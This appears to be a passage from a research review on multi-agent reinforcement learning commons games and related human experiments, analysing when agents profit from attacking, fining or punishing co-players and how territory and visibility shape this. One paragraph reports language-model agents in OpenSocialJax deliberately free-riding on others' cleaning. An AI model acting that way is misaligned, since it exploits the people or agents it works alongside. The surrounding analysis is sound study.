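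The self-interested agents lost most of their advantage on the Partnership map, where each room has two entrances. They averaged 21 apples, compared with 45 for agents trained on the group's reward. An agent that guards one entrance gains little if its partner neglects the other or strips the room of apples.

Leibo and colleagues knew from earlier work that agents rarely learn this kind of partnership, but they needed some good partners as test opponents. They trained these partners by penalising agents for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. The agents came to treat the line as a wall, guarded the entrance on their own side and harvested their half sustainably. They did so because splitting the room had given each of them something close to private property, not because they had learned to trust a partner. This is good evidence that security from others is what makes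 restraint profitable.

The scores are limited evidence about walls because Leibo and colleagues trained each algorithm only once per map, and the maps differ in more than their entrances. The reversal between selfish and group-rewarded agents is more convincing than the gap between 16 and 99, because it compares agents on the same map and appears with all three algorithms. But selfish agents don't always do this well behind walls. In SocialJax, groups needed a good deal of reward sharing to do their best on the closed map.

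The average also doesn't show how the apples were divided. Sixteen players averaging 99 collect about 1,590 in total. If four of them held all the rooms, each could have about 400 while the other twelve had none. Agapiou and colleagues note that agents could in principle avoid such inequality and harvest just as much by taking turns in the rooms, but they have never seen agents learn to do so. Melting Pot's main score would not reward turn-taking, because it does not measure how returns are distributed.

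### A short time-out can cost a whole room

A hit can matter for much longer on a map with rooms than in an open orchard, where the length of the time-out limits what an attacker can gain. On Agapiou and colleagues' Partnership map, a player that has been shot never reappears inside the apple-growing region. It has to come back through a corridor where an occupant can easily shoot it again.

In the port meltingpot-pz, a player can lose much more than the 4 frames of its time-out. The time-out matters little in an open orchard, but the player returns at one of the map's spawn points. If the orchard is in a room and that point is outside it, the player may have lost the harvest for the rest of the episode. The port's documentation lists monopolised orchards as a bad outcome because agents spend time on control that they could have spent harvesting.

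### Territory, where the walls are the resource

In Melting Pot's Territory games, agents compete for walls. A player can fire paint up to two squares, so where a wall is two sections thick, the player can paint through to the side facing its neighbour. Leibo and colleagues describe this as somewhat aggressive, though less so than shooting.

An agent in Territory earns reward from the walls it has claimed wherever it is, so it gives up much less reward by attacking than an agent in the commons game, which misses out on apples while it chases a rival. But it risks losing the fight and everything it owns.

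Suppose two neighbours hold 20 sections each with 800 steps to go. At 0.01 points per section per step, each expects another 160 points if they leave each other alone. Under the 2021 rules, one hit was enough to win, and newly claimed sections began to earn points after 100 steps. A winner that takes over all its neighbour's sections expects $160+20\times0.01\times700=300$ points, and the loser gets nothing. If we ignore the time needed for painting, fighting raises an agent's expected score when its chance of winning is above $160/300$, or 53%, so a slight advantage in aim or surprise is enough.

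That threshold rises to 70% if other neighbours claim half of the vacant sections first, because the winner can then expect only 230 points. It also rises if the attacker has to shoot through walls, since a destroyed section never gives anyone reward again. Late in the episode, new claims have less time to produce reward, so with 200 steps left the agent needs a 67% chance of winning even if it gets every section.

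The three Territory maps differ in how obvious they make borders. In Territory: Rooms, each of nine players starts in its own room. Territory: Open also has nine players but no separate rooms. In Territory: Inside Out, five players start around the edge of a maze that changes every episode, so they must settle new borders each time as they move inward.

Leibo and colleagues explain how peace in Rooms can break down. An agent that invades a neighbour leaves its own room undefended. This gives other agents a reason to invade that room, which leaves their own rooms open in turn. The documentation for meltingpot-pz describes similar wars that destroy the walls, and truces in which everyone paints a small safe corner and leaves the valuable contested walls unused.

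The 2021 self-play scores suggest that selfish agents can go either way:

| Map | A3C, own reward | OPRE, own reward | V-MPO, own reward | V-MPO, group reward | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory: Open | 77.3 | 60.6 | 62.6 | 23.0 | 4.8 |
| Territory: Rooms | 236.3 | 220.3 | 54.4 | 233.3 | 10.4 |

A section claimed at the very start is worth about 9 points over the episode. In Rooms, the selfish A3C agents each scored the equivalent of holding 26 sections throughout, while the selfish V-MPO agents scored the equivalent of six. V-MPO can clearly learn to paint, since it scored 233 when trained on the group's reward. The most likely explanation for the selfish V-MPO agents' low score is that they fought, but scores alone can't establish this, and there was only one training run of each kind.

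If fighting was the cause, agents using one algorithm fought while agents using the other two did not, on the same map and with the same kind of reward. Rooms also differs from Perolat and colleagues' walled orchards, where twelve agents competed for four regions and most of them could gain one only by displacing another agent. In Rooms, every player starts with a region, and an attack can only add to what it has.

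### People dividing a commons

Experiments with people can separate the two parts of the mechanism, because an experimenter can provide security without anyone having to fight for it. In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008) had 33 groups of five students harvest tokens worth one cent each on a shared grid. As in the commons game, tokens grew back faster next to other tokens.

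In the first round, anyone could harvest anywhere. Every group emptied the grid, in 82 seconds on average, and participants collected about 180 tokens each. The researchers estimated that a restrained group could have collected about 540 per person. Some groups then played a second round in which each participant had a plot covering a fifth of the grid. Others could still enter it, but each token they stole carried a 10% chance of a fine.

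Groups that had voted for the plots collected 278 tokens per person, compared with 178 in groups that had voted them down, and their tokens lasted 290 seconds, compared with 86. Groups that had plots imposed on them did equally well, with 289 tokens per person, so willingness to cooperate doesn't explain the difference.

Protection didn't have to be complete. Thieves were fined 5 tokens the first time they were caught, 10 the second time and 15 after that. Stealing a token therefore brought an expected gain of half a token for someone who had never been caught, no expected gain after one catch, and an expected loss after two. Participants stole about 16 tokens each, mostly from just across the border. They stole more when their neighbour's plot was fuller than their own, but not in retaliation for earlier thefts.

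In the third round, the grid was open to everyone again. Groups that had owned plots still collected more than in the first round, but divided the tokens less equally. Those who had voted for plots tended to keep harvesting cautiously, which benefited those who had voted against plots.

People can also create territories by agreement. In *TURFS in the lab* (Janssen and Ostrom, 2008), groups shared a similar resource over three rounds, always with open access. (TURFs are territorial use rights for fisheries, which put a fisher or a community in charge of one area.) Groups that couldn't communicate depleted the resource quickly every time. When participants could talk face to face, they informally agreed to divide the space and harvest more slowly. Those who had taken part in an earlier experiment with private plots were better at making rules, though their rules largely copied those plots.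 Newcomers needed an extra round to do as well but came up with a wider variety of rules.

The agents in the commons game can't negotiate, so shooting is their only way to obtain a territory. People who can fight don't always settle ownership by strength. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson let participants forage and fight over virtual food they could exchange for cash. When the food grew in patches, whoever arrived first was more likely to win a dispute. This convention did not appear when the food was spread evenly, and costly fights were rare.

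## How do the cost and effect of the attack change its use?

In Gathering and the original commons game, an agent loses only time by firing the beam, and a hit removes the target from play. Other games penalize the attacker for each hit, deduct points from the target instead of removing it, or reward agents for hitting particular co-players. These rules affect whether a selfish agent has a reason to fire, and at whom.

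### What a hit costs and what it yields

| Attack | Attacker's points at once | Target's points at once | What the attacker may gain later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the other player's coin (Coins) | +1 | −2 | Nothing more |
| Time-out beam (Gathering) | 0 | 0 | Apples the target would have eaten |
| Fining beam (Harvest and the 2018 Cleanup) | −1 | −50 | Nothing, unless the target changes its behaviour |
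| Fine plus 25-step time-out (Gallego's Cleanup) | −1 | −50 | Apples the target would have eaten |

In Coins, the harmful act itself earns reward, so an agent can profit from it without aim or foresight. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained selfish agents in 100 separate runs, and the agents converged on picking up coins of every colour.

Temporarily removing another player benefits the attacker only indirectly, as in Gathering. The same is true in HarvestPatch, a commons game in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), where tagging removes a player for 50 steps.

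The attacker receives no apples or points from a fine, so it ends up one point worse off unless the target changes its behaviour. Raising the fine from 50 points to 500 would not change this.

The version of Cleanup that Gallego uses combines a fine with a time-out, so an attacker can again gain by removing a competitor. Suppose the target was picking 0.2 apples per step and four other agents share equally what it leaves behind. A 25-step time-out leaves them five apples. The attacker gets 1.25 of these, slightly more than the 1 point it loses by attacking, if aiming takes no time. The target loses 55 points, 50 from the fine and five from the apples it misses.

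Either beam can serve as punishment if being hit makes the target stop doing whatever provoked the attack, but a fine is a much stronger deterrent. In the earlier example of an agent that collects 50 apples per episode, a 50-point fine reduces the target's reward by forty times as much as a 25-step time-out. The time-out does little to deter the target, but designers who replace it with a fine remove agents' immediate reason to fire.

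### When punishment pays

For a punisher to come out ahead, the target has to change its behaviour, and the punisher has to share in the benefit.

Say an offence, such as stripping a thin patch, earns the offender $b$ points and draws a hit with probability $p$. A fine of $\delta$ makes the offence unprofitable when

$$p\,\delta>b.$$

When a hit carries a fine of 50, an agent should give up an offence worth one apple if it expects to be hit more than 2% of the time.

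Now suppose that it takes $h$ hits to change the target's behaviour, each costing the punisher $\epsilon$, and that the change adds $G$ apples to the harvest of $n$ agents who share it equally. Leaving aside the time spent aiming, punishment pays the punisher when

$$\frac{G}{n}>h\,\epsilon.$$

With five agents and four hits that each take 1 point from the punisher, the punisher profits only if $G$ exceeds 20 apples. The group gains only if $G>h(\epsilon+\delta)$, which is 204 apples. Between 20 and 204, the punisher profits while the group loses, because the target takes nearly all of the loss. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) describes punishment as destroying value twice, since both sides lose and nobody receives anything.

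Even when an agent would gain by punishing an offender, it does better if another agent does it, because it gets the same $G/n$ and keeps the $h\epsilon$ points it would have lost by punishing. If every agent waits for another to act, the offender goes unpunished. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) models it with players who contribute to a common pool but leave a separate type of player to fine defectors and lose some of its own payoff with each fine.

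Independent learners also have difficulty learning to punish, because a target usually changes its behaviour through training over many episodes, while the punisher's learning rule credits a shot only with rewards from the same episode. The punisher loses reward when it fires, and its co-player's later improvement appears to be a change in the environment unrelated to the shot. A shot can bring a net gain in reward within an episode only if the target has already learned to respond to being shot, for example by leaving the patch.

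These difficulties are smaller in Coins, where an agent can punish its partner by taking the partner's coins. The punisher earns a point for each coin, and with only two players it can't leave the punishing to someone else. Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent that punishes this way. It starts by cooperating and estimates how much its partner gains from each departure from the cooperative policy. When the total passes a threshold, the agent takes coins until the partner has lost more than it gained, then cooperates again.

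Always cooperating earned a partner 33 points more than always grabbing against the punishing agent, but 41 points less against an unconditional cooperator. A new selfish agent trained against the punishing agent learned to leave the other player's coins alone. However, Lerer and Peysakhovich programmed the rule for when to punish, and two ordinary selfish learners never found it.

### Envy and guilt

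Hughes and colleagues gave agents a motive to use the fining beam by changing what they maximise. They adapted a model of inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes, from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In a group of $N$, agent $i$ receives at each step

$$u_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,0).$$

The $\alpha$ term is the envy penalty from Take apples, extended to more players. The $\beta$ term penalizes an agent for being ahead, which the team treats as a crude model of guilt. Because agents eat at different times, the formula compares running totals $e$ instead of single rewards. Rewards count for less in these totals as they get older, and every agent can see everyone's total. The team got its strongest results with $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.05$.

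Envy can make a fine worth more to the agent that imposes it. Suppose that in a group of five, one co-player is 10 points ahead of an envious agent and the other three are level with it. The agent's envy penalty is $\tfrac{5}{4}\times10=12.5$ per step. A hit puts the leader far behind, but the agent loses 1 point and now trails the other three by 1 point each, so its penalty becomes $\tfrac{5}{4}\times3=3.75$. Giving up 1 point therefore reduces its envy penalty by 8.75.

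In Harvest, one envious agent among five kept the orchard productive by fining agents that overharvested. The group collected more apples, over a longer part of the episode, than five selfish agents did. Hughes and colleagues nonetheless call the result grossly inefficient, because the group lost so much reward to fines. Each fine destroys 51 points, so it must lead to 51 extra apples for the group to break even. Guilt helped only a little in this game, even when all five agents had it.

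The pattern reversed in Cleanup, where envy brought no improvement. Groups of five guilty agents did well without relying on fines, and two of the five regularly cleared large amounts of waste. Hughes and colleagues point out that Harvest requires agents to refrain from an action, which a well-timed fine discourages. A fine can also discourage an agent from lingering in the Cleanup orchard, but it doesn't teach the agent to clean the water. Guilt does, because cleaning produces apples for others and so shrinks the guilty agent's lead.

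Timing mattered as well. When the team delayed the envy signal, so that it no longer coincided with overharvesting, effective policing did not develop.

The formula does not depend on how a co-player got ahead, so an agent that harvests a dense patch skilfully and does no damage is as good a target for fines as one that strips a thin patch. In Harvest, the agents that are ahead are often the ones overharvesting, because overharvesting gives an immediate lead. Hughes and colleagues add that agents may learn to avoid the punisher by harvesting less, and that punishers have reason to spare one another for fear of retaliation. These are arguments for why fines might mostly hit overharvesters, and their theoretical model assumes that they do.

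### Paying agents to punish

Another solution is to reward the punisher. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, did this in a foraging game with 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points. One kind is poisonous, but the poison has no effect for the first 100 steps after an agent eats it. After that, every berry the agent eats is worth only 1 point. The delay makes it hard for agents to learn which berry is poisonous.

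The researchers compared three sets of rules. In the first, no berry was taboo. In the second, eating the poisonous berry marked the eater by changing its colour in the other agents' view. In the third, a second, harmless berry had the same effect. Hitting any agent took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. If the target was marked, the shooter also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappeared. Each population had 12 agents, eight of which played in each episode.

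Agents first learned to stop shooting unmarked co-players. They then got better at aiming at marked ones and hit them more often. Agents started avoiding the taboo berries only after that, and hits fell again. Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison.

Agents with taboos on both a poisonous berry and a harmless one spent less time poisoned than agents with a taboo on only the poisonous one. Late in training, they also ate fewer taboo berries overall, although twice as many kinds were forbidden. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, their later account of this work, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) explain that the extra rule gives agents more practice at enforcement, which they then apply to the rule against the poisonous berry.

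The group's total reward benefited only in the middle stages of training. Each hit on a marked agent takes 20 points from the group, and avoiding the poison saves an agent 3 points per berry, so a hit must stop agents from eating about seven poisoned berries to be worthwhile. Enforcing a useless rule adds to those losses. The more lasting benefit was accuracy, as some populations with only the poison taboo relapsed into shooting unmarked agents, while populations with both taboos did not.

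Agents in this game therefore mostly shot rule-breakers, but the rule-breakers had not harmed anyone else. Poison affects only the agent that eats it, and the second berry affects nobody. Agents aimed at marked co-players because the game rewarded them for it, and they would have enforced any other rule for the same reward.

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, varied how punishing affected the punisher's own score. Five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs and could punish after each round. The punisher lost 10 points and the target lost 3, whereas the fine in Harvest takes little from the punisher and much from the target. Agents that punished a defector got back either 7 or 12 points, depending on the experiment. Each experiment ran for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds and had 20 repeats.

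With a refund of 7, an agent still lost 3 points by punishing a defector. No population learned to punish or cooperate, even though justified punishment improved an agent's reputation and, in some experiments, agents could choose partners by reputation. Every population learned to cooperate when the refund was 12, which gave an agent a net gain of 2 points for punishing a defector.

The rewards for punishing also determine how accurate a punisher has to be. If every hit lowers the punisher's reward by $\epsilon$ and hitting an offender adds $B$, the punisher gains on average when more than a fraction $\epsilon/B$ of its hits land on offenders.

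| Game | Cost of a hit | Payment for hitting an offender | Share of hits that must land on offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo berries (Köster and colleagues) | 20 | 35 | 57% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, low payment (Dasgupta and Musolesi) | 10 | 7 | Never pays |
| Prisoner's dilemma, high payment (Dasgupta and Musolesi) | 10 | 12 | 83% |

When agents could punish only their own partner, they often punished cooperators at first, which discouraged cooperation. After about 140 episodes they learned to punish defectors and spare cooperators, and cooperation rose quickly at around episode 350. When outsiders did the punishing, a larger share of the early punishment went to defectors, and the population cooperated sooner. But outsiders never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors became rare before every agent had learned to tell them from cooperators.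 Populations with direct punishment cooperated somewhat less in the end but earned more reward, because they wasted less on punishment.

Some language models also punish the wrong players. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters punished higher contributors more, while one with 32 billion punished low contributors.

### Learning what the group punishes

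In both of these experiments, the designers decided what counted as an offence. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents learned this from one another's behaviour. The game was Allelopathic Harvest, the sixteen-player berry game. Each colour of berry grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half prefer green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, so others can spot agents that aren't planting.

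Each agent trains a classifier network to predict from the current view whether the group would shoot. The training data cover every occasion when any agent had a co-player in range, and record whether it fired. The agent then receives a bonus of 0.2 for a hit if the classifier predicts a shot, and a penalty of 0.4 if it doesn't. Apart from any effect on the berries, an agent gains from shooting overall if the classifier predicts more than two thirds of its hits. But a berry is worth 1 or 2 points, so an agent can still gain by shooting a rival to get one more berry, despite the penalty.

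Over 20 runs, groups of these agents converged on one colour more often than ordinary learners did, and they earned more. The total number of hits hardly changed, so the improvement must have come from whom they hit. Agents that planted the dominant colour became safer compared with grey agents and those planting the second most common colour, both of which hold the group back.

The classifier, though, learns to predict what the group punishes, whether or not the punishment benefits the group. Early shots are partly random or aimed at rivals for a berry, and the bonus amplifies whatever pattern they happen to form. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. In these groups, the others may shoot an agent that plants red, even though half the group would prefer a shift to red.

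Successful enforcement also leaves agents with fewer offences from which to learn enforcement. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifier at a fixed point for this reason. When they let training continue in a variant of Clean Up, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell. They suspect that the classifier forgot how to treat offences that had become rare, or that it learned from stray shots at cooperators. The outsiders in Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiment may have had a similar problem, and the harmless taboo may have worked partly because it kept giving agents offences to practise punishing.

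### Punishing in proportion to harm

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, define defection by its effect on another agent's reward. Each agent first trains a network to find the co-player actions that would reduce its own reward most. An action counts as defection if the network gives it a higher probability than random choice would. The agent punishes worse defections more heavily and punishes less often if earlier punishment failed to reduce a co-player's defections.

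The punisher loses as much as the target. In Coins, each loses up to 1.1 points, just over the value of a stolen coin. Agents using the method learned to leave each other's coins alone, and the pair's total was 24.6. When the team replaced the trained network with an untrained one, punishment no longer tracked harm and the total fell to 0.01. *D3C*, in which agents learn to mix one another's rewards, also produced cooperation in Coins but took longer. Several other learning methods did not, although their agents could punish.

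Tang and colleagues also tried a version of the norm-learning agents in Coins. Both agents ended up punishing everything, collecting their bonuses and neglecting the coins. A bonus for punishing can lead agents to attack regardless of what the target has done.

Agents using the adaptive method punished defectors but not cooperators. They gradually stopped punishing opponents that always defected. Removing this adjustment made almost no difference when all agents used the method, because they soon stopped provoking one another.

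The results don't show that punishing benefits the punisher. Tang and colleagues prove that their agents converge to cooperation in a public goods game, where five players each decide whether to put 1 point into a pool that triples and is then split equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of that point and so loses 0.4. If four co-players each fine a non-contributor $\delta$, contributing is better when $4\delta>0.4$, or $\delta>0.1$. The cost of punishing others doesn't affect this comparison because it is the same whether or not an agent contributes. Agents choose whether to contribute, but a fixed rule makes them punish, so they can't avoid this cost by leaving punishment to others. The reported scores also leave out the costs of punishing and being punished.

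In the team's foraging game, the offence does harm other players. Some of the twelve agents sharing the map can eat forbidden berries worth 4 points instead of the usual 3, but doing so permanently reduces the value of ordinary berries to 1. Adaptive punishment stopped them from eating the forbidden berries, and the group scored 439 in total, compared with 61 when the network was untrained.

However, the network measures harm to the punisher, not to the group. In Coins, stealing a coin harms both, because the victim loses more than the thief gains. In Gathering, every apple a co-player eats is one the punisher can't have, so the same network might well classify ordinary picking as an offence.

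## Does it matter what agents can see and whom they can recognise?

An agent can't punish overharvesting that it doesn't notice, or retaliate against an attacker it can't tell from bystanders. What agents observe may therefore affect whether an agent gains by harming a co-player, even if the rules and rewards stay the same. Four kinds of information matter: where the resource is, where nearby co-players are, which co-player is which, and what each has earned or done.

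### Seeing apples and rivals

An agent that can see only a small area may have no apples in view, so it gives up little by attacking, even when there are plenty of apples elsewhere on the map.

Agents also need to see apples to spare them. In the commons game, regrowth depends only on apples within two squares, so an agent can recognise the last apple in a patch with even a small field of view, but it needs a far larger one to notice that the whole orchard is running out.

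More accurate information about a resource usually helps a learner, but not always. Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, simulated a single agent harvesting a renewable stock, and merged neighbouring stock levels so that the agent couldn't tell them apart. In most cases the agent learned around 10% faster but ended up with a lower reward. In some cases it learned faster and earned more. Because there were no other agents to attack, these results concern only how well an agent manages a resource. They also report that imperfect observation can help several learners overcome a social dilemma.

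A wider view of co-players helps both the attacker and its target. In the earlier two-agent model with scarce apples ($q=0.5$, $N=25$, $c=5$), an attack is worthwhile because $qN=12.5$ exceeds $c$. If a narrow view makes the attacker spend ten more steps searching for its target without picking any apples, $c$ rises to 15 and the attack is no longer worthwhile. But if a wide view lets the target see the attacker coming and dodge, reducing $q$ to 0.15, then $qN$ falls to 3.75, which is below the original $c$ of 5, and the attack isn't worthwhile either.

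The shape of the view matters too. Agents in Gathering can't see behind themselves, so an attacker can approach unnoticed from there. In the versions of Harvest and Cleanup used in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018), each agent sees a window of 15 by 15 squares centred on itself, so it can't see another agent without being visible to it. This should make ambushes harder.

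These effects on aiming and dodging are inferred from reasoning alone. Leibo and colleagues did not vary the view in their Gathering experiments, and *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) also uses a fixed window of 15 by 15 squares. Comparing papers with different windows doesn't help much, because their maps, rules and learning methods also differ.

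### Recognising an attacker

Suppose an attack in a group of five brings the attacker a net gain of 1.5 apples, and the victim later retaliates with a time-out that makes its target lose five apples. If the victim recognises the attacker, the attacker has a net loss of 3.5 apples. If all co-players look alike and the victim picks one at random, the attacker's expected loss from retaliation is only $5/4=1.25$ apples, so it still gains 0.25 apples on average. In a group of twelve, the expected loss from retaliation falls to about 0.45 apples. Anonymity spreads the losses from retaliation over bystanders, much as removing a rival spreads the benefit over the remaining agents. With only two agents, the victim always knows who attacked it.

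Recognition deters an attacker only if its victims can remember what it did. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, agents act only on their current observation, which doesn't show who fired earlier, so they can't single out past attackers for retaliation. A visible mark can replace memory, as in the game with taboo berries, where agents that broke the rule changed colour.

Recognition can also make aggression more profitable. An agent that can tell its co-players apart could learn to attack the one that dodges worst, or to leave alone the one that shoots back. This is also an argument rather than an experimental result.

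Seeing others' rewards matters most to agents that care about them, since an envious agent must know who is ahead to target the leader. A selfish agent might use the same information to find a rich patch to invade or a skilled competitor to remove. Hiding rewards may instead encourage harm by neglect. In *OpenSocialJax*, language-model agents saw only their own rewards, and with nearly every model, fewer agents did most of the cleaning as the trials went on. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents may have credited harvesting with rewards that the team's cleaning had made possible. However, one agent wrote that it could rely on the others' cleaning while it harvested, which sounds more like deliberate free-riding than a misunderstanding. Separating the two explanations would require comparing these agents with others that see everyone's rewards.

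### Named and anonymous groups in Clean Up

In the most direct test of recognition, people and learning agents both played the river-cleaning game Clean Up (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*). *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a revised account of the same experiment with the same results. The experiment mainly measured how much players contributed to a public good, so it bears on harm by neglect and not on attack.

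The 120 human participants played in 24 groups of five. Each group played seven episodes with identifiable members and seven with anonymous members, and each episode lasted about two minutes. Half the groups played the identifiable episodes first. Participants were paid £15 plus half a penny per point.

In the identifiable condition, each player had its own colour, and five bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, all the other players were lavender, and participants saw only their own bar. In both conditions, participants saw a window of 27 by 27 squares, which left part of the map hidden about 94% of the time.

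The learning agents had a motive to protect their reputations. Each one's reward was its ordinary reward from the game plus

$$r_i=-\alpha\max(\bar c-c_{\text{self}},0)-\beta\max(c_{\text{self}}-\bar c,0),$$

where $c_{\text{self}}$ is a running count of the agent's own recent cleaning and $\bar c$ is the group's average. The researchers drew $\alpha$ from between 2.4 and 3.0 and $\beta$ from between 0.16 and 0.20, so an agent lost about fifteen times as much for cleaning one unit less than average as for cleaning one unit more. They trained 120 agents for each condition, then tested them in 24 groups of five over seven episodes.

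| Average per episode | Identifiable | Anonymous | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: group's points | 1,227 | 982 | +25% |
| People: steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | +18% |
| Learning agents: group's points | 604 | 339 | +78% |
| Learning agents: steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | +41% |

All four differences are statistically significant ($p<0.0001$). People and learning agents played with different settings and episode lengths, so their raw scores aren't comparable.

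Both papers describe the anonymous human groups as failing to cooperate, and the 2025 version says anonymity "destroys" cooperation. That is too strong, since these groups still did 85% as much cleaning and earned 80% as many points as the groups whose members could identify each other.

In the human data, the gain from not cleaning also depended on how many others cleaned. A player who cleaned for at least 76 steps in an episode counted as a cooperator. When all five cooperated, each collected 372 apples on average, but a lone defector among four cooperators collected 466. When nobody cooperated, each collected 110, while a lone cooperator among four defectors collected 150. Clean Up therefore gave these players a reason to defect when the others cooperated (greed), but not when the others defected (fear).

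In the identifiable condition, players could both tell one another apart and see how much each had cleaned, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. In the questionnaire, 94% of participants said they had paid attention to the five bars, compared with about a third for the single bar. Participants also reported more concern about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 1.8 when anonymous). The bars clearly mattered to participants, but colours alone might have had some effect too.

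The result for learning agents is less surprising given that their extra reward depends on how their cleaning compares with the group's, and the anonymous condition degraded that information. The 2021 paper says that agents received it only for co-players within nine squares, while the 2025 version describes substantial noise. If an agent can't detect that it has cleaned less than the others, this reward gives it no reason to clean more. Hughes and colleagues expect anonymity not to affect agents with any of several other cooperative motives, such as inequity aversion, because these depend on how rewards are distributed and not on who receives them.

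Identifiable groups also took turns at the river more consistently. On a scale from 0, where one member takes every turn, to 1, where all five rotate, people scored 0.62 when identifiable and 0.58 when anonymous, and learning agents scored 0.75 and 0.56. Members of identifiable groups overlapped more in where they cleaned, so recognition did not lead them to divide the river into territories. Turn-taking accounted for about 29% of the gain in human groups' scores and 47% of the gain in learning agents' scores, according to a statistical analysis.

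Players could fine one another in both conditions. Human participants had to give up 4 points to take 40 from someone else, so groups with identifiable players could have aimed fines at those who never cleaned. But neither paper reports how often players used fines, so it is unclear whether recognition made people attack one another more or less.

### Harvesting with a limited view

Other experiments have limited how much of a shared resource people can see. In *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons* (Janssen, 2013), groups of five students collected tokens worth two cents each on a 29-by-29 grid, in a game much like the one in the earlier experiment with private plots. Players could not attack one another. In some groups, everyone saw the whole grid and everyone's earnings. In the others, players saw only the tokens and players within six cells, and saw a player's earnings only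 while that player was in view. Each player kept the same number throughout, so players could recognise one another when they met.

Each group played six four-minute periods, three with a text chat beforehand and three without. Some groups started with the chat periods and others with the periods without chat. The paper's text mentions 23 groups, but its breakdown and statistical analysis cover 22. The harvests below come from the coefficients of Janssen's regression and are for a group's first three periods. A well-coordinated group could collect about 665 tokens.

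| | Period 1 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **No chat, full view** | 293 | 281 |
| **No chat, limited view** | 306 | 246 |
| **Chat, full view** | 411 | 515 |
| **Chat, limited view** | 416 | 456 |

Groups with a limited view did slightly better at first, though the evidence is weak. A direct comparison of first-period earnings gives $p=0.08$, and the regression shows no significant early advantage. Janssen's explanation is that most people cooperate as long as they think others are doing so. With a limited view, they take longer to notice that somebody is harvesting too fast, so they keep cooperating for longer.

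The advantage didn't last. Without chat, harvests fell by about 30 tokens per period under a limited view and barely changed under a full one. With chat, they rose by about 20 tokens per period under a limited view and by 52 under a full one. Groups made similar agreements under both views, often to leave isolated tokens alone and divide the grid into five parts, but participants with a limited view couldn't check whether others kept to them.

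Participants were also more likely to break such agreements when nobody could see them. Every player could see six cells in each direction, so participants with no one else in view knew they were unseen. They then took tokens with fewer neighbours, which does more damage to regrowth. The difference was clearest in the periods with chat. Janssen did not assign people to be seen or unseen, so part of the difference may reflect where they chose to go, but it is the best evidence in these experiments that people overharvest more when others can't see them.

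A follow-up suggests that how far players can see matters less than their chance to talk. Janssen, Tyson and Lee (2014), in *The effect of constrained communication and limited information*, combined these data with data from 22 new groups that could chat only while harvesting, so typing took time away from collecting tokens. In the new groups with a limited view, messages reached only players within six cells. Groups improved less after communication when they could chat only while harvesting, but the size of the view made no significant difference to how much they improved. With only four to seven groups in each treatment, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

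In all these experiments, the limited view hid tokens, players and earnings together, so we can't tell which of the three mattered. The results also depend on people adjusting their behaviour to what they expect of others. An independent learner has no such expectations built in, so it might respond quite differently to a limited view.

### Reputation and the time-out beam

Wu comes closer to testing how information affects tagging. In Wu's version of Harvest, agents hold opinions of one another, from −1 to 1. An agent thinks less of a co-player that eats one of the last two apples in view, stands near it in a bare area, or fires at an agent in good standing. Agents see co-players they think badly of in red and all others in yellow, but they don't recognise individuals. Wu varied how far opinions spread: not at all, to agents within five squares, or to everyone.

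Agents with reputations spent less time in time-out than agents without them, regardless of how far opinions spread. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of information, because each agent also receives its own reputation as a reward at every step. A perfect reputation gives as much reward per step as eating an apple. Agents average little more than 110 apples per episode, so reputation can easily make up most of the reward they are trying to maximise.

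Comparing the three ranges of gossip is more informative, since agents receive a reward for reputation in all of them. When opinions reached everyone, agents aimed more of their shots at co-players with bad reputations, and the group harvested the most apples. But compared with local or no gossip, agents also spent slightly more time in time-out, and their rewards were less equal. Wu suggests that an agent with a bad reputation became a target for the whole population, and that repeated time-outs may have kept it from repairing its reputation. Shooting such an agent doesn't damage the shooter's reputation, so sharing opinions more widely can make some co-players safer to attack.

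## What if agents are rewarded or selected for outdoing others?

A selfish agent in a plentiful orchard has no reason to remove a peaceful rival, because it can't pick any faster with the rival gone. That changes if the agent also wants its co-players to earn less. Give agent $i$ in a group of $n$ the objective

$$U_i=R_i-\frac{k}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j,$$

which is its own return minus $k$ times the average return of its co-players. With $k=0$ the agent is selfish, and with $k=1$ it maximises its relative payoff. A negative $k$ makes it want the others to do well.

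### Attacking when there is plenty

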